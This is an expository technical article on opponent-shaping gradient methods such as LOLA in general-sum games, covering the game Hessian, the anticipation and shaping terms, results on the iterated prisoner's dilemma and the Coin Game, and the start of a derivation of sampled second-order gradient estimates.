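# Learning-aware gradient methods for general-sum games and their second-order terms

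## General-sum games and naive gradient learning

Learning-aware gradient methods are training rules for agents that learn in one another's presence. An agent using one improves its behaviour by small gradient steps, which it computes by taking into account that the other agents are also learning and that its own behaviour affects what they learn. Choosing one's own updates to steer another agent's learning is called opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other learning agent in the game, whether or not its interests conflict with one's own. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed the original method, LOLA, in which an agent differentiates through the learning step it expects its opponent to take. This introduces second derivatives into the update, and much of the later work tries to estimate, control or avoid them.

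Learning-aware gradient methods are meant for general-sum games, in which the players' payoffs need not cancel out, so the players can all gain or all lose. A negotiation between a buyer and a seller is general-sum, unlike chess, where one side's win is the other's loss. Agents in these games that each use ordinary gradient steps to increase their own return often settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them.

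### Policies, returns and naive learners

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. A list of numbers, called parameters, determines the policy. There may be five of them, or millions if the policy is a neural network. Players 1 and 2 have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is player 1's expected total reward when both players follow their policies, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. It depends on both players' parameters, though player 1 controls only θ₁. The loss is the negative of the return, L₁ = −V₁, so maximising the return minimises the loss. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to use returns, and more mathematical papers tend to use losses.

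*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a differentiable game as a set of players, each with their own parameters and a loss that depends on everyone's parameters. Each loss must have continuous second derivatives but need not be convex (bowl-shaped), so the definition can include neural networks.

The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the list of slopes of V₁ in each of player 1's own parameters, and it points in the direction in which V₁ rises fastest. A naive learner follows it. When both players are naive, each round of learning is

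θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₂ ← θ₂ + α ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where α is the step size and both right-hand sides use the old parameters. This is simultaneous gradient ascent. What makes it naive is that player 1 computes its step as if θ₂ were going to stay where it is, while θ₂ moves at the same moment. In terms of losses, one can stack the two gradients into a single vector ξ = (∇₁L₁, ∇₂L₂), the simultaneous gradient, and the pair of updates becomes θ ← θ − αξ.

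Small enough steps of this kind reduce a single loss, but that guarantee does not hold with two losses because ξ is generally not the gradient of any one function. There may be no single function that the players' joint steps reduce.

### Second derivatives and the game Hessian

Second derivatives measure how slopes change. For example, f(x, y) = x² + 3xy has slope 2x + 3y in x and slope 3x in y, so its gradient is (2x + 3y, 3x). The slope in x changes by 2 for each unit of x and by 3 for each unit of y. The slope in y changes by 3 for each unit of x and doesn't change with y. The Hessian of f is the 2×2 matrix of these four numbers, with rows (2, 3) and (3, 0). The two 3s are the mixed second derivatives, found by differentiating once in each variable, and they are always equal for a single smooth function.

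Suppose that f is player 2's loss, and that player 1 controls x and player 2 controls y. The slope of f with respect to y is 3x, so a naive player 2 lowers y when x is positive and raises it when x is negative. Player 1's choice of x therefore determines the direction of player 2's update, and the mixed second derivative measures this influence. When each player has many parameters, the mixed second derivative is a matrix with one entry for each pairing of a player 1 parameter with a player 2 parameter.

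A game has several losses, and its second derivatives fit into one larger matrix, the game Hessian H. For two players it has four blocks:

| | Derivative in θ₁ | Derivative in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gradient, ∇₁L₁ | ∇₁₁L₁ | ∇₁₂L₁ |
| Player 2's gradient, ∇₂L₂ | ∇₂₁L₂ | ∇₂₂L₂ |

Here ∇₁₂L₁ means L₁ differentiated first in θ₁ and then in θ₂. The top row comes from player 1's loss and the bottom row from player 2's, so the mixed blocks need not match and H is generally not symmetric. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) calls this matrix the Hessian, while Letcher and colleagues call it the game Jacobian in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*.

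*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) splits the matrix as H = H_d + H_o. The diagonal part H_d contains the blocks ∇₁₁L₁ and ∇₂₂L₂, which describe how each player's gradient changes as that player moves. The off-diagonal part H_o contains the two mixed blocks, which describe how each player's gradient changes as the other player moves and supply the second-order terms in LOLA's update. H can also be split into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and most games have both. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending one shared function, and if the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the simultaneous gradient only rotates.

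### Nash equilibria and stable fixed points

The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can do better by changing only its own parameters. With neural networks, one can hope at most for a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by making a small change to its own parameters. At such a point, each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters is zero and each diagonal block is positive semi-definite, so no player's loss curves downward in its own parameters. These conditions do not involve the mixed blocks.

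That omission can make a Nash equilibrium a poor target. Letcher and colleagues' shaping paper gives an example in which both players have the same loss, L₁ = L₂ = xy, with player 1 controlling x and player 2 controlling y. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because if y = 0, player 1's loss is zero whatever x is, and if x = 0, player 2's loss is zero whatever y is. But if the players move together to x = t and y = −t, both losses become −t², which falls without limit as t grows. The origin is therefore a saddle, and this shows only in the off-diagonal blocks, since both diagonal blocks are zero. Naive learners still do well in this game. Each step multiplies x − y by 1 + α and x + y by 1 − α, so unless they start exactly on the line x = y, they move away from the saddle and their losses keep falling.

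The alternative is the stable fixed point, where every player's own gradient is zero and the game Hessian H is positive semi-definite. Since H may not be symmetric, this means that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every displacement v. Near a fixed point the simultaneous gradient is approximately Hv, so the condition means that after a small displacement, the players' combined descent direction has, to first order, no component pointing away from the fixed point. The saddle at the origin of the shared-loss game does not meet this condition.

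The word "stable" promises more than it delivers, though. Change one sign, so that L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. The origin is the only Nash equilibrium, the simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), and the game Hessian has 1 and −1 in its off-diagonal corners and zeros on the diagonal. Its symmetric part vanishes, vᵀHv is zero for every v, and the origin counts as a stable fixed point. Yet a naive step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx), whose squared distance from the origin is

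(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, and the players spiral outward for every positive step size. After a hundred steps with α = 0.1, they are about 1.6 times as far from the equilibrium as when they began. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle forever. Letcher and colleagues deliberately chose the weak inequality to keep this origin in the class, because a good learning rule ought to reach it even though naive learning does not.

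The stability of a fixed point also doesn't show whether players would benefit from leaving it. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) considers L₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and L₂ = y²/2 + 2xy, where the origin is again a Nash equilibrium that both players would benefit from leaving. Adding 2y² to the first loss and 2x² to the second changes neither player's gradient nor the game Hessian, so naive learners move exactly as before, but leaving the origin now makes both players worse off. A term in a player's loss that depends only on the other player's parameters does not affect the simultaneous gradient or anything computed from it. The prisoner's dilemma has a large term of this kind.

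### The test games

Most experiments on opponent shaping use three games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are those Foerster and colleagues used:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1: D | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so in a single round mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play repeatedly, here with γ = 0.96, and can base their choices on earlier rounds. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, so it is fully described by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible previous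 round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). In gradient learning the parameters are usually the log-odds of these probabilities, which can take any real value and still yield valid probabilities. Two such policies generate a Markov chain over the four outcomes, so the return has an explicit formula that can be differentiated exactly, without sampling.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Its probability of cooperating is 1 in the first round and 1, 0, 1, 0 after the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1 per round and two unconditional defectors each earn −2, and both pairs are Nash equilibria of the iterated game. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when it cooperates again and the opponent retaliates. At γ = 0.96,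 the loss outweighs the gain. The iterated game therefore has a cooperative equilibrium that the single round lacks, but whether learners find it is an open question.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Letcher shows by a change of variables that the game is equivalent to the spiralling game. If the players show heads with probabilities (1 + x)/2 and (1 + y)/2, player 1's expected payoff is xy and player 2's is −xy. In the iterated version, the players again have policies made up of five probabilities. In the 2017 experiments, naive learners with exact gradients never settled at the equilibrium in 50 runs. They ended with nearly deterministic policies, which an opponent can easily exploit. *Discovering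 Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between learning methods in which the naive learner came last of seven at iterated matching pennies.

The third game, the Coin Game, comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but when an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Two agents that take every coin they can score zero on average, since half of each one's pickups take 2 points from the other. Both score higher if each leaves the other's coins alone. Cooperation requires a sequence of moves and also memory, because an agent cannot tell from the current grid who took which coins earlier. Foerster and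 colleagues used recurrent neural networks as policies. No formula for the return exists for these policies, so the gradients have to come from sampled play. Their naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. Raw scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the rules vary. Foerster and colleagues put one coin on the board at a time, while Lee and colleagues use two, on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around.

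### Why naive learners drift to defection

In the IPD, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners with exact gradients averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of constant mutual defection. When Lee and colleagues paired each of nine methods with a copy of itself in an IPD with different payoffs, naive learning earned the third-lowest reward. These learners could have played tit-for-tat, so something in the gradient must lead away from it.

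Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain most clearly what that is. In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. Setting b = 2 and c = 1 and subtracting 2 from every payoff reproduces the table above. They consider players who react only to the other's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. A player's reciprocity, r = p − q, is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the other's moves.

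Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which each player cooperates. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and r₂ more than that after a cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁, and substituting gives

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 2 alone controls the first term. Player 1 can change only x₁, and raising it increases player 1's payoff only if r₂ is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 in the standard game. Discounting raises this threshold slightly, to about 0.52 at γ = 0.96, because the reward for cooperating arrives a round late.

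If p₂ and q₂ are independent and uniformly distributed, r₂ exceeds the threshold of 1/2 with probability 1/8, and both players exceed it with probability 1/64. Unless both do, at least one player's gradient lowers both of its cooperation probabilities. Once these are near zero, so is its reciprocity, and the other player no longer gains by cooperating. At mutual defection, neither player's gradient points back toward cooperation.

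Restricting players to reactive strategies simplifies the algebra, but the pull towards defection does not depend on that restriction. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, computed the payoff gradient over all four conditional probabilities for a player facing a copy of itself. On an evenly spaced grid of 6,561 policies, the gradient lowered all four probabilities for 3,269 policies and raised all four for 1,424. The benefit was ten times the cost, which favours cooperation far more than the IPD's factor of two. The drift also occurs in learners that do not use gradients. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let pairs of selfish learners try small random changes and keep those that raised their own payoff. At b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6%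 of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

In simulations by Wolfe and Plotkin, 2,500 selfish gradient learners that all played one another converged to defection when they shared one learning rate, but to a forgiving form of tit-for-tat when their rates varied widely. Forgiveness (q) collapses first in these populations, but the slow learners still have a high p at that point, which leaves enough reciprocity for cooperation to become advantageous. A pair lacks this remaining reciprocity, and two learners on their own still ended in defection even with noise added to their updates.

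A pair of naive learners could escape this outcome only through the quantity that each treats as fixed. Player 2's incentive to cooperate contains the factor br₁ − c, and player 1 chooses r₁. By cooperating more after cooperation and less after defection, player 1 could reverse the direction in which player 2 learns. The dependence of player 2's gradient on player 1's parameters is the lower-left block of the game Hessian, ∇₂₁L₂, which the naive update omits.

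## The LOLA update: differentiating through the opponent's next step

LOLA brings the missing block into player 1's update by changing the function that player 1 climbs. A naive learner follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent follows the gradient of its return against the policy that the opponent will have after one more learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, whose step is

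Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that player 1 assumes for player 2. It may differ from player 2's actual step size, as Willi, Letcher and colleagues point out in *COLA* (2022). To compute the step, player 1 also needs player 2's return function and parameters, or estimates of them.

### Deriving the update

Substituting the step into player 1's return gives the LOLA objective:

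V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

Player 1's parameters affect player 1's return both directly and through player 2's step, because player 2's gradient depends on how player 1 plays.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion can replace V₁ by its tangent at the current θ₂. The objective then becomes approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η ∇₂V₂ · ∇₂V₁

where the dot is the inner product. Both gradients are slopes in player 2's parameters. ∇₂V₂ points where player 2 is about to move, and ∇₂V₁ points where a move by player 2 would help player 1 most. Their inner product is positive when player 2's learning helps player 1 and negative when it hurts. A LOLA agent therefore looks for parameters that earn a high return now and that also bring player 2's learning into line with player 1's interests.

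The last step is to differentiate in θ₁. Both gradients in the inner product change with θ₁, so the product rule gives one term for each, in addition to player 1's ordinary gradient:

| Term | Formula | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | ∇₁V₁ | Player 1's return if player 2 stayed put |
| Anticipation | η ∇₁₂V₁ ∇₂V₂ | The change in player 1's own gradient once player 2 has moved |
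| Shaping | η (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁ | Player 1's influence on where player 2 moves |

Player 1 adds α times the sum of these terms to θ₁. The anticipation term multiplies player 2's expected step by the mixed second derivative of player 1's return, so it corrects player 1's gradient for the opponent's new position. The shaping term contains the mixed second derivative of player 2's return, the block that naive learning omits. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the blog post that announced LOLA, explains the shaping term with two agents, Alice and Bob. One factor describes how Alice's return changes with Bob's policy, and the other describes how Bob's learning step changes with Alice's policy. Their product measures how Alice can alter Bob's step to her advantage.

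Each second-order term is a product of derivatives of two returns, so doubling every payoff doubles the learner's own gradient but quadruples the anticipation and shaping terms. A look-ahead rate is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, chose payoffs of up to 40 points for single-round games so that the second-order terms would matter, and notes that iterated games have a similar effect because they add up the rewards of many rounds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, that sum is 25 times the average reward per round.

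The original LOLA update leaves out the anticipation term. Foerster and colleagues treat ∇₂V₁ as a constant when they differentiate in θ₁, because their interest was in shaping the opponent's learning direction, and they left the effect of the omission to future work. Their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

In general, this is no longer the gradient of the objective it came from. Letcher and colleagues restored the anticipation term in their paper on stable opponent shaping, and noted that the version of LOLA built on the sampling method from *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) already contains it. Willi and colleagues also keep the term, but *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still gives the update without it. Two papers that compare a new method with "LOLA" may therefore be using different baselines.

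With or without the anticipation term, the timing in the objective is slightly wrong, because it evaluates player 1's new parameters as if player 2's next step already responded to them. When both players update at once, player 2 responds to the old parameters, as Letcher and colleagues note, so a change in θ₁ can affect player 2's learning only from the following update.

### Taylor and exact LOLA

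The Taylor expansion is optional. Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of the original objective directly, and Willi and colleagues call the result exact LOLA, as opposed to Taylor LOLA. Exact LOLA follows

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂₁V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

with both gradients of V₁ evaluated at player 2's forecast parameters, θ₂ + Δθ₂, instead of the current ones. Anticipation needs no term of its own here, because player 1 already computes its own gradient at the place where it expects the opponent to be. Expanding the formula in η gives back the three terms of the Taylor form plus a remainder of order η², so the two forms agree when η is small.

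The word "exact" has a second meaning in this literature. Foerster and colleagues use it for the Taylor update when they compute its derivatives from a formula for the return rather than from sampled play. Willi and colleagues would call these "exact" agents Taylor agents.

At large look-ahead rates the forms can diverge badly, because a linear approximation is unbounded. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.5 and its parameter is the log-odds of cooperating. The slope of the probability is then 0.25, so under the linear approximation a step of 8 raises the probability by 2, although it can rise by at most 0.5. A Taylor agent can therefore greatly overestimate how much it would gain by influencing its opponent.

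Hutter saw the consequences in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. The players could condition their moves on a prediction of the opponent's move. With exact LOLA, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome at intermediate values of η. With the Taylor form, results changed drastically once η was large, and each learner went straight, expecting this to force the other to swerve.

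### Predicting a step without shaping it

Anticipation is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, had each player forecast the opponent's next strategy and compute its own gradient against the forecast. They considered games with two actions per player, where a strategy is a single probability. If α and β are the probabilities with which the two players choose their first action, the first player's gradient is

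∂V₁/∂α, evaluated at (α, β + γ ∂V₂/∂β)

where γ is the prediction length, the counterpart of LOLA's look-ahead rate and not a discount factor. The forecast depends on α, since player 2's gradient does, but Zhang and Lesser treat it as a fixed number when they differentiate. Player 1 therefore adapts to the step it expects and makes no attempt to change it.

In these games each return is linear in each player's probability, so the rule reduces exactly to the own gradient plus the anticipation term. Letcher and colleagues call the general version LookAhead. The methods so far differ in which terms they keep:

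| Method | Own gradient | Anticipation | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no |
| LookAhead | yes | yes | no |
| LOLA as first published | yes | no | yes |
| LOLA with the restored term | yes | yes | yes |

Anticipation alone reverses the outward spiral of naive learners in the game with L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. Player 1's return is −xy, player 2's expected step is ηx, and the mixed second derivative of player 1's return is −1, so player 1's anticipation term is −ηx. For player 2 it is −ηy. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − αη)² + α². At α = η = 0.1 this factor is about 0.990, so after a hundred steps the players are at about 0.61 times their original distance, compared with 1.6 times under naive learning. Zhang and Lesser proved that with a small enough prediction length their rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every two-player,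 two-action game.

Shaping would have done the same job here. In any two-player zero-sum game, V₂ = −V₁, and substituting this into the formulas turns both second-order terms into

−η ∇₁₂V₁ ∇₂V₁.

This is −η times the gradient, in θ₁, of half the squared length of ∇₂V₁. Since player 2's own gradient has the same length, each term pushes player 1 towards policies against which player 2 has little to gain by changing. In zero-sum games, then, leaving out the anticipation term halves the correction, and doubling η restores it. The two terms differ only when the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed.

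### A worked example

The following game, constructed here for illustration, separates them:

V₁ = −x²/2 + y

V₂ = xy − y²/2.

Player 1 controls x and player 2 controls y. For example, x could be the money player 1 spends on equipment for player 2, and y could be player 2's output, from which player 1 profits. More equipment makes higher output worthwhile for player 2, whose best choice is y = x.

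A naive player 1 accounts only for the cost of its spending x. Its gradient is −x, so it cuts spending to zero. Player 2's gradient is x − y, so its output y moves toward x, and play converges to (0, 0), where both returns are zero.

Now let player 1 use LOLA while player 2 remains naive. Player 1's return contains no product of x and y, so its mixed second derivative is zero and the anticipation term vanishes. LookAhead would therefore leave player 1 exactly where naive learning does. The shaping term doesn't vanish. Player 1 gains 1 for each unit of y, and player 2's gradient rises by 1 for each unit of x, so the shaping term equals η. Player 1's total gradient is η − x, play ends at x = y = η, and player 1 receives

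V₁ = η − η²/2.

This is 0.375 at η = 0.5 and reaches its maximum, 0.5, at η = 1. That is also the most player 1 could get by committing to a level of spending before player 2 chose, because player 2 would answer with y = x, and x − x²/2 is largest at x = 1. Beyond η = 2, player 1 does worse than a naive learner.

Setting η = 1 makes the LOLA objective match player 2's long-run response. In the long run, y rises by one unit for every unit of x, while one look-ahead step in the LOLA objective raises y by η units per unit of x. An η below 1 understates the long-run response, so player 1 spends too little, and an η above 1 overstates it. Setting η to player 2's true step size, which may be tiny, would predict the next step accurately but would be a poor guide to where play will settle.

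Now suppose both players use LOLA with all three terms. Player 2 expects player 1 to take a naive step, −ηx, towards lower spending. The mixed second derivative of V₂ is 1, so player 2's anticipation term is −ηx. Its shaping term is zero because player 1's naive gradient, −x, does not depend on y. Player 2's total gradient is therefore (1 − η)x − y. Player 1 still settles at x = η, so output settles at y = η(1 − η). At η = 1, player 1 spends 1, player 2 produces nothing, and player 1's return is −0.5.

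| η | V₁, V₂ when only player 1 uses LOLA | V₁, V₂ when both use LOLA with all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | −4, −6 |

Player 2 makes a mistake by preparing for a spending cut that doesn't happen. It models player 1 as a naive learner, which would cut spending, but player 1 keeps x at η to influence player 2. If both players use the original update, without the anticipation term, player 2 behaves as a naive learner in this game and y = x, so the left-hand results apply to both cases. Taylor and exact LOLA give the same results because each return is linear in the other player's parameter.

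Anticipation fails here because it relies on a false forecast of player 1. It succeeded in the spiralling game, even though both players forecast each other imperfectly. Shaping relies on the same model of the opponent. This example therefore does not show that anticipation is harmful in general or that shaping is the useful term.

### From shaping to tit-for-tat

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA adds nothing to the ordinary gradient update. Defecting earns player 2 one point more whatever player 1 does, so player 1's policy doesn't affect player 2's gradient. The mixed second derivative is therefore zero, as are the anticipation and shaping terms. LOLA can make a difference only when the policies let one player's behaviour change what the other gains by cooperating. Repeating the game makes this possible. Hutter made it possible in a single round by letting the players respond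 to predictions of each other's moves, and LOLA learners then cooperated.

The shaping term can also favour a threat. In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split 10 dollars either evenly or 8 to 2 in the proposer's favour, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The responder always accepts an even split and learns how often to accept an uneven one. Because 2 dollars is better than nothing, a naive responder always learns to accept more often. But the more often it accepts, the less reason the proposer has to offer an even split. This effect enters the responder's shaping term with a negative sign. With η = 1, Hutter found regions in which it outweighed the immediate gain, so a LOLA responder learned to reject uneven offers more often.

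Tit-for-tat combines such a threat with a reward. A simplified iterated prisoner's dilemma, again constructed here, shows how the shaping term produces both. Player 1 cooperates with probability p after player 2 has cooperated and q after it has defected. Player 2 cooperates with a constant probability y. As before, a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Leaving out constants, the average payoffs per round are

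V₁ = 2y − [py + q(1 − y)]

V₂ = 2[py + q(1 − y)] − y.

Player 2's gradient is 2(p − q) − 1, so the threshold for player 1's reciprocity, p − q, is again one half. Player 1's own gradient is −y in p and −(1 − y) in q. Both are negative because cooperating lowers player 1's payoff and a naive learner's gradient omits its effect on player 2's future behaviour.

The shaping term supplies that credit. Player 1 gains 2 − (p − q) from each unit of y. Raising p by one unit increases player 2's gradient by 2, and raising q by one unit reduces it by 2. The shaping term is therefore

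+2η[2 − (p − q)] in p

−2η[2 − (p − q)] in q.

If all three probabilities start at one half, the sum of own gradient and shaping is −0.5 + 4η in p and −0.5 − 4η in q. A naive learner, with η = 0, lowers both at the same rate and remains unresponsive to player 2's behaviour. With η above 1/8, a LOLA learner raises p and lowers q, so it rewards cooperation more often and punishes defection more often. Once p − q passes one half, player 2's own gradient points towards cooperation. At the starting point, the anticipation term would add a further η in p and subtract η in q, which is the same direction as shaping but a quarter of the size.

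Shaping also helps maintain reciprocity after cooperation has emerged. Against an opponent that nearly plays tit-for-tat, a player's own gradient favours unconditional cooperation because this avoids retaliation. But unconditional cooperation gives the opponent an incentive to defect, so the shaping term counteracts the move towards it. Hutter tested this in the single-round game with predictions by starting pairs of learners close to a tit-for-tat-like policy, with about 95% cooperation after predicted cooperation and 5% after predicted defection. Cooperation between naive learners began to decay after a few hundred updates, while LOLA learners maintained it for the full 1,000, though they became more forgiving than their starting policy.

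How reliably this works depends on the look-ahead rate, as in the worked example. Hutter varied η from 0.1 to 100 while keeping both learners' true step size at 1, with 100 runs at each value. At the low end, the learners behaved almost like naive learners and defected. Cooperation was nearly certain around η = 3 and less reliable at higher values, though still the most common outcome. Results in the iterated game were similar. A learner with η = 3 gained no advantage over one with η = 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it averaged 33.0 points to its opponent's 9.8, so an agent's designer may have reason to choose η strategically.

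### The original experiments

The experiments of 2017 used the update without the anticipation term. Foerster and colleagues first paired each learning rule with a copy of itself in the two iterated matrix games, with memory-one policies and 50 training runs per condition. They tested both exact derivatives and score-function estimates from sampled play:

| Learners | IPD: reward per round | IPD: tit-for-tat | Matching pennies: Nash | Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward |
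|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% | 0.06 |

LOLA closed nearly the whole gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation with exact derivatives, and most of it with sampled derivatives. Lee and colleagues repeated the exact-derivative experiment in 2026 and obtained −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

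Foerster and colleagues describe the tit-for-tat percentages as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat, but these cannot be the share of runs that ended with two tit-for-tat players. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, the average reward would have been about −1.8 even if every other pair had always defected. Constant defection seems to score near 20% on this measure. The learned policies are better evidence. Most LOLA agents cooperated in the opening round and after mutual cooperation. After a round in which only one player had defected, each tended to copy the other's last move. Naive learners defected in every situation.

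The anticipation term appears to matter little for this result. Letcher and colleagues included it and still found that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat. LookAhead agents, which have the anticipation term but no shaping term, mostly defected. LOLA and LookAhead differ only in whether the agent differentiates through the opponent's step, so comparing them ties cooperation to shaping more directly than comparing LOLA with naive learners does.

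In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on playing heads about half the time. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent doesn't exploit an opponent's imbalance for immediate gain because that would expose it to the opponent's next step. This fits the zero-sum formula above, in which the shaping term reduces what the opponent can gain by moving. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 here instead of 0.96 because it made learning more stable.

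Self-play results don't show whether an agent benefits from using LOLA against an opponent that doesn't use it. In a separate IPD experiment with exact derivatives, LOLA averaged −1.28 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other (−1.99 each) and worse than two LOLA agents (−1.04 each). A player therefore earned more with LOLA than with naive learning against either type of opponent. The LOLA agent also earned more than its naive partner, so some of its gain came from cooperating less often than its partner did.

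Foerster and colleagues then ran a round-robin tournament in which each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA played against two forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and two methods that adjust action probabilities directly: policy hill-climbing and WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which learns faster when it is losing. LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies. These were not demanding opponents by later standards, since none was designed to influence what its opponent learned, and LOLA had the advantage of exact derivatives. In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested LOLA with a fitted model of its opponent against a stronger field that included several later shaping methods. It again did better in the IPD, where it came second of nine, than in matching pennies, where it came sixth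 of seven.

Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test whether LOLA could work with neural networks and sampled gradients. They trained recurrent networks with 32 hidden units on batches of 4,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this share was about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour. The two agents' combined gain per coin averages zero if they ignore colour, as naive learners do. It rises to 0.2 points at a 60% share, 0.6 at 80% and 1 with full cooperation.

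The share of own-colour coins does not show whether the agents had learned to reciprocate. An agent that never took the other's coins, however the other behaved, would score even higher and be easy to exploit. Later papers claim less for the original method with neural networks. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) attributes LOLA's tit-for-tat result to tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for each situation. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) credits the proximal variant, not the original, with achieving cooperation that an opponent cannot exploit in the Coin Game.

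## Estimating the second-order term from sampled play

In games without a formula for the return, such as the Coin Game, a LOLA agent must estimate every factor of its update from episodes of play, including the mixed second derivative ∇₂₁V₂. Standard reinforcement learning code returns zero for this derivative, and a correct estimate is much noisier than an estimate of an ordinary gradient.

### The score-function estimator

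Let P be the probability of an episode, and let R₁ and R₂ be the discounted total rewards that the players collect in it. Player 1's return V₁ is the sum of P × R₁ over all possible episodes. Once the moves are known, R₁ is just a number, so only P depends on the parameters. Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇₁V₁ = Σ R₁ ∇₁P = Σ P R₁ ∇₁log P = E[R₁ ∇₁log P].

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so an agent can estimate it by playing. P is a product of the environment's probabilities and both players' action probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating in θ₁ leaves only the terms for player 1's own actions. Their total is player 1's score, S₁, the sum over all rounds of ∇₁log π₁ for the action taken. The gradient becomes

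∇₁V₁ = E[R₁S₁],

and the agent never needs to know the rules of the environment. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE.

If a player cooperates with probability c and its parameter is the log-odds of cooperating, each cooperation adds 1 − c to the score and each defection subtracts c. The score averages zero and is positive when the player cooperates more often than expected under its policy. An update along the score multiplied by the return therefore raises the probability of cooperating if episodes with unusually many cooperations also had unusually high returns.

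The mixed second derivative takes one more application of the same step. Player 2's gradient is E[R₂S₂]. Player 2's score contains only player 2's action probabilities, so θ₁ enters this average only through P, and differentiating brings down a factor of S₁:

(∇₂₁V₂)ᵀ = E[R₂ S₁ S₂ᵀ].

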